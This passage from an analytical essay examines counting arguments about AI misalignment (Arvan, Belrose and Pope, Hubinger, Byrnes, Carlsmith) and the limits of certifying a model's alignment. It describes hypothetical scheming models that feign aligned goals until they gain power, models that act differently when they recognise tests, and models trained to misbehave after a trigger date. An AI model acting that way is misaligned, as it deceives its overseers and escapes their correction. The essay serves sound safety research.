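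Both decisions are defensible readings of the first law, which doesn't define harm or include a way to weigh one harm against another. Real constitutions have similar gaps. Anthropic's original list included a principle of choosing the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", which could justify overriding a user for the sake of everyone else. Members of the public who helped write another constitution proposed principles that contradicted each other.

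Courts and legislatures face the same difficulty and limit it by following precedent, hearing appeals and amending unclear laws. A study by He and colleagues tested two computer versions of this approach on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots. One rewrote ambiguous rules, and the other told the panel of models judging the scenarios which method of interpretation to use. Both made the panel agree significantly more often on whether a response complied with a rule.

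They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the panel thinks a response complies, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For a panel of ten, this is 1 bit when the vote is five to five, about 0.47 when it is nine to one, and zero when everyone agrees. A low value shows that the judges interpret the rule the same way, but their interpretation may differ from that of the people who wrote it. Models with similar training data could easily make the same mistake, as several did with the digits in the grid puzzles.

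Rewriting a rule produces more words, which someone has to apply in turn. Kripke's sceptic exploited this regress when Jones explained "plus" in terms of counting.

One response, which draws on the later Wittgenstein, is that no rule fixes its own use, and that people apply rules in the same way because they share training, social groups and culture. On this view, adding exceptions whenever a machine does something wrong will never be enough, and the best way to explain a rule is to show people using it in many natural settings. Machines are also more literal than people on this account, because they follow formal instructions without this shared background.

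That seems right about older software but doesn't fit language models well. Models learn from an enormous record of how people use words, and the failures in this section don't come from taking examples too literally. The model trained on insecure code generalized far beyond its examples, apparently because of what such code suggests about its writer, whereas a more literal learner would have changed only how it wrote code.

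Tan and colleagues have an experiment that shows how words can affect training without ending the regress. They first trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob." Then they fine-tuned it on answers in Spanish and capital letters, with "You are Bob" before each one. The sentence worked as an inoculation against Spanish, almost as well as an explicit statement that the model speaks Spanish. Nothing in the sentence mentions Spanish, so it could only have worked because of how the model had learned to respond to it. (In the same experiment, "You are Alice", which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well.)

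An ordinary sentence such as "this is for a class" presumably works in the same way, through what a model learned about classes and teachers in pretraining. A sceptic can still say that the sentence has infinitely many interpretations, including one that permits sabotage on Tuesdays. No experiment will refute this, because it is a point about what the words could mean. The teaching control instead measures what one particular model learns with and without those words.

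The second question is usually more urgent for designers, because they only need to exclude the misreadings of a principle that their model would otherwise learn. But they may not know which those are. Graham and colleagues checked their economics answers by hand and found them defensible and confined to the topic. A reader who approved those answers for training would have had little reason to add a sentence about criminal justice.

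## The argument that alignment is impossible because too many functions fit

Designers who approve a set of economics answers without seeing what a model will learn from them might still find out by testing the model more widely. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that no amount of testing could be enough. His opinion piece in *Scientific American* summarizes a longer paper in the journal *AI & Society* that draws on Goodman's riddle and Kripke's paradox.

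Arvan compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both rules fit everything anyone could have observed before that date. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to work out what they have learned largely by observing their outputs and internal activity.
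2. Researchers can observe a model in only a tiny share of the situations it might face, and they can't safely observe it with real power over people.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions also fit them and differ only under some later condition.
4. So no observations can show that a model has learned an aligned function.
5. So a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned, whatever the evidence.

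Line 3 is the grue problem with lying in place of blue. Line 4 follows if "show" means ruling out every alternative. But line 5 is about probability, and none of the earlier lines is. To reach it, Arvan needs a further premise, such as that all the functions that fit are about equally likely.

Infinitely many rules can have a small total probability. Suppose that for each future New Year's Day, there is one rule that answers honestly until that day and lies from then on. The rule with the earliest date has a probability of 0.1%, the next has 0.05%, and the probability keeps halving with each later date. Together these rules have a probability of 0.2%, which leaves up to 99.8% for the rule that always answers honestly. These probabilities are invented, but they are possible even with infinitely many lying rules.

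It also isn't clear that the misaligned functions outnumber the aligned ones. For every rule that has a model start lying on some date, another has it switch harmlessly to British spelling on that date. Both sets of rules are infinite, so we can't say what proportion is misaligned without first deciding how much weight each rule gets.

### After January 1, 2026

The 2026 date in Arvan's example has passed. If the rival rule is a simple switch from truth to lies on that date, a model that kept answering as truthfully as before was not following it. But Arvan could change the date to 2027 or any later year, and the argument would have the same form, because each date that passes rules out only one rival. Read literally, even the original rule may have survived, because it has the model lie after gaining power over humanity, and no model gained that power.

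Nobody can examine an emerald after $t$ until $t$ arrives, but researchers can test in advance how a language model will respond after $t$. The model has no clock of its own and gets the date from its input, such as a system prompt or a news story, so researchers can put next year's date in a prompt today. If the weights stay the same, the model will respond just as it would to the same input next year.

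This makes a pure date switch fairly easy to look for. A switch that depends on real power is harder to find, because researchers would have to fake the evidence of power convincingly. Arvan points out that models can sometimes recognize tests, and a model that can tell a simulated power grid from a real one receives different inputs in the two cases. His argument is therefore more worrying for conditions that people can't simulate than for dates.

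Arvan concludes that people can get adequately aligned AI only the way they get other people to behave adequately, through police, armies and social practices that deter bad behavior. But his argument applies to deterrence too. If an AI has responded to deterrence so far, its record fits both "responds to deterrence" and "responds to deterrence until 2030." The same is true of people, yet few customers conclude that a shopkeeper who has always been honest is almost certainly about to cheat them. Anyone who trusts deterrence because it has worked so far is already judging hypotheses by something other than how many fit the record.

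### What counting predicts about addition

Belrose and Pope argue against a similar inference about scheming, where an AI pretends to share people's goals while planning to gain power. The argument is that a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, because it would behave well in training as a means to that goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith described this argument in a report on scheming, but didn't endorse this strict form of it.

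Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Consider a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are $10{,}000^2 = 10^8$ possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

In an experiment they cite, the network trained on 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

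$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

A function picked at random from these would get about 0.005% of the remaining problems right. The share that would get more than half right is roughly 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$, which is too small for Belrose and Pope's software to handle. If each function were equally likely, the network would have no realistic chance of learning to add. But networks trained on these problems do generalize to new ones.

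The counting argument also conflicts with practice, where wider networks usually generalize better. It implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the extra ones are bad.

Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-back examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. The poisoned networks usually had weights close to those of the good ones, so ordinary training passes near many bad solutions without settling on them.

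There is a strong objection to the step from line 3 to line 5. Nearly all the functions that fit a language model's training text give nonsense on all other inputs, so the same step would imply that a chatbot answers every new prompt with nonsense.

The objection doesn't show that models will do what people want in unfamiliar conditions. The test sums had the same range of lengths as the training sums, and several of the fine-tuned models described earlier failed as soon as the numbers got longer. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but an estimate that low needs more support than the failure of one argument for scheming. Matthew Barnett agrees that counting is weak evidence but thinks their estimate is too confident. He points out that developers might accidentally reward scheming during training.

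### Equal probability for what?

The missing premise in both arguments is a version of the principle of indifference, the principle that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favor any of them. It works for dice, but Belrose and Pope note that people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. A tumbling die can also take any orientation in space. If we gave all orientations equal probability, we would expect dice to come to rest on their edges and corners.

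The answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Here are three ways of doing it for a model that has been honest so far:

| Possibilities with equal probability | Probability that the model stays honest |
|---|---|
| It stays honest, or it doesn't | 1/2 |
| It stays honest, or it starts lying in one of the next 99 years | 1/100 |
| As in the row above, but it may instead stay honest and change its spelling in one of those years | 100/199, or about 1/2 |

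The evidence about the model is the same in every row. Similarly, the two emerald speakers disagreed because they had different ideas of which stones counted as alike.

A May 2026 review of counting arguments makes the point with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until someone specifies how to draw the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disk.

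The review compares describing AI in terms of goals to drawing a flat map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Training changes a network's weights, and describing the result as a choice among goals may distort the proportions in the same way. The reviewer doesn't dismiss all counting arguments, but thinks they should persuade us less the further they are from how training works.

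One reader objected that harmless goals make up a small share under almost any way of dividing up the possible goals, unless one deliberately builds them in. The reviewer replied that hardly any of the possible sets of genes for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet most such creatures have legs because natural selection favored them. This is a good answer to the claim that a small share means a small probability. But it isn't reassuring, because the reviewer also says that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favors harmlessness in the same way.

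The same difficulty affects *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which argues that safe AI systems have zero volume among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. The straight line also has zero volume among the curves $g_c$ through the three points in the opening section, because it is the single case $c = 0$, yet people find it at once.

### Counting programs instead of functions

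Evan Hubinger agrees that counting functions is a mistake, but he thinks Belrose and Pope have refuted only that way of counting. He would instead count the programs or weight settings that produce each function.

Solomonoff induction halves a program's weight for every extra bit the program needs. Suppose a program for a straight line needs 100 bits, while a program that memorizes the training points needs 500 bits to store them, plus more bits to specify what it does elsewhere. All the memorizing programs together then have a weight of about $2^{-500}$, however many different things they do elsewhere, and the line has a weight of about $2^{-100}$. The line is therefore about $2^{400}$ times more likely.

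Counting this way favors generalization. Researchers saw a similar tendency when they set small networks' weights at random and mostly got simple functions. Hubinger therefore thinks the addition example has no bearing on a counting argument about scheming if that argument counts programs.

The same method shows what happens to Arvan's long list of dates. Suppose a switch to lying could come on any of the next 10,000 days. Specifying one day takes about 13.3 bits. If the rest of the clause, "and lie from then on", takes another $c$ bits, the total weight of all 10,000 rules compared with the honest rule is

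$$10{,}000 \times 2^{-(13.3 + c)} \approx 2^{-c}$$

The number of dates cancels out. If $c$ is 20, the lying rules together are about a millionth as likely as the honest one, even with a million possible days. The result depends on how much complexity the clause adds in a real network, and we can't learn that by counting dates.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that a scheming model may not need such a clause. Its goal stays the same throughout, and it behaves well while it is weak and badly once it is powerful because that is the best way to achieve almost any goal. Helpfulness is only one goal, and a great many others would lead to this behavior. Byrnes thinks the same point can be made in terms of simplicity. The string "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if nothing specifies the rest, the model will end up with some arbitrary goal.

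This is more persuasive than Arvan's version, because a schemer's change of behavior follows from its goal and what it knows about its situation. But Byrnes assumes an AI that is already capable of long-term planning and deception. He accepts that if this kind of scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting is negligible evidence for disaster. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, since the AI must keep track of both the truth and its cover story, though he suspects that this matters very little.

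Nora Belrose replied to Hubinger that nobody had shown an idealized prior over programs describes the training of real networks. She asked for a counting argument based on a more realistic mathematical model of real networks. Hubinger said he would welcome one, but that it is hard to connect such a model to something as high-level as deception. He also said he had no airtight proof that deception is likely.

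Zack Davis, who writes about AI and rationality, asked what counting functions adds to the argument once they are weighted by simplicity. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose, but that follows only because every ticket has the same chance. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Davis also pointed to CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of the levels mostly corrected the agent's behavior, even though countless odd rules also fit those levels.

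One reply to Davis was that people can still count possibilities if they weight each one by its probability. That is true, but the probabilities then determine the result. Davis doesn't think this makes alignment easy, because the simplest function that fits the training data may be one that nobody wants. After reading Byrnes's comment, he lowered his rating of Belrose and Pope's essay.

### Carlsmith's weaker version

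Carlsmith prefers what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so we should give substantial weight to the possibility that training produces one, unless we have some reason to think it doesn't. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, he admitted that this argument isn't rigorous and gave an example to explain its appeal.

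Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he very likely went to a Chinese restaurant. Then we learn that he played golf the week before, when he could have chosen among 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options would have misled us about that outing, but Carlsmith doesn't think this tells us much about the restaurant.

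He takes the same view of the discovery that networks generalize. It shows that training produces some kinds of function more readily than others, but it bears on scheming only if we know which kinds those are and whether schemers are among them. A bias toward simple functions might make schemers more likely or less likely. Belrose and Pope think it makes them less likely, partly because networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

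Carlsmith's example works because people know enough about restaurants to treat 1,000 Chinese restaurants in a city as evidence that many people there eat Chinese food. The number of goals a person can imagine for an AI isn't evidence of this kind about training. Still, he only wants people to take scheming seriously until they have better evidence, and he says that good evidence about training's inductive bias could quickly outweigh the count. Arvan's line 5 makes the much stronger claim that misalignment remains far more probable however much evidence anyone collects.

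### Models trained to change on a date

Researchers have deliberately trained language models to behave well when the prompt gives one year and badly when it gives a later one. So real networks can represent functions like the ones in Arvan's example, and training can produce them.

But the researchers' training data specified the switch by including examples with both years, so a model that ignored the date would have had a higher loss. Ordinary training data contain no such examples, so learning to lie from 2027 onward wouldn't lower a model's loss. Deliberate training shows that a model can learn such a function, but not how often it would do so without those examples. Goldstein and colleagues likewise had to reward the mistakes to get their poisoned networks.

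An ordinary dataset could accidentally reward a switch in behavior. Suppose developers correct a model's lies only in conversations that look like tests. "Tell the truth when someone is checking" would then fit the rewards better than "tell the truth". This is a more specific form of Barnett's worry, and because it depends on what the developers reward, they can look for it by examining their training process. Doing so could not shorten Arvan's list of imaginable rules.

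### Can any procedure certify a model?

Even if line 5 fails, line 4 may still hold, and some researchers have tried to prove versions of it. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers a procedure that classifies a model as aligned or misaligned. The procedure is *sound* if it never classifies a misaligned model as aligned. It is *complete* if it classifies as aligned every model that is aligned on all possible inputs. It is *tractable* if its running time is at most polynomial in the model's size. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

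One theorem is that checking even a simple property of a standard neural network on every input is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few experts expect, any method that always gives the right answer will take impractically long on some networks. *The Alignment Trap* presents a similar hardness result. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem implies that no method always works, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to today's language models, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision.

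These are worst-case results about all networks. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts lists correctly, but programmers can prove that a particular sorting program does. Likewise, a developer needs to verify only one model, and could choose a design that is easier to check. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model, but the results don't rule it out.

The other theorem concerns evidence, and Agarwal illustrates it with a model that takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $x$ is above a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. The model counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every $x$ outside the gap between those values. A tester who never tries a number in the gap can't tell them apart, so they must reject both or risk approving the misaligned one. With $n$ tests, some boundary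 between aligned and misaligned models always makes the tester reject aligned models across a range of thresholds at least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide.

This is a simple version of Arvan's line 4, but the proof assumes that the tester sees only outputs. Someone who can read the weights can check directly whether $\theta$ is above 0.05. Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if P = NP, which seems wrong for a procedure that can inspect the model. The hardness theorem is still enough to establish the three-way conflict if P ≠ NP.

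Agarwal then asks what is possible if one gives up a single property:

| Property given up | What remains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact proofs about fairly small networks | Running time can grow exponentially |
| Completeness | Proofs that cover a chosen range of inputs | No guarantee outside that range |
| Soundness | Estimates from tests of how often a model fails | The tests have to resemble real use |

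To illustrate the second row, Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. Its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. The calculated range is often wider than the true one. For example, if $x$ is between 0.5 and 1, the method may treat the two terms in $x - x$ separately and give a range of −0.5 to 0.5, even though the result is always 0.

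The method certified the network on regions covering up to 49% of the required inputs and was inconclusive on regions covering 64% or more. This is weak evidence for the theory, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation. The network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case no sound method should have certified it on the whole range. The method also reads the weights, so the theorem about testers who see only outputs doesn't explain why it was inconclusive on the larger regions. The experiment does show that a proof can cover all of the infinitely many inputs in a region, which no finite list of tests could do.

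These methods are far from working on large language models, so developers mostly rely on the approach in the third row. They need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, by the same calculation as for random training examples. Running that many tests is feasible for short chatbot conversations that a computer can grade, but not for decisions about running a real power grid. *The Alignment Trap* makes a similar point about learning from rare catastrophes. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

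A distribution shift would also undermine the estimate. Testing a model on three million prompts dated 2026 wouldn't bound its failure rate in 2027 if its behavior changes that year, though testing on prompts with later dates would help. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which property the claim gives up, which inputs it covers and what it doesn't cover.

All three kinds of assurance also need a specification, as do proofs that ordinary software is correct. Agarwal assumes one exists, in the form of a score for every possible model. For Arvan's honest model, someone would have to define "tell humans the truth" for every conversation the certificate covers.
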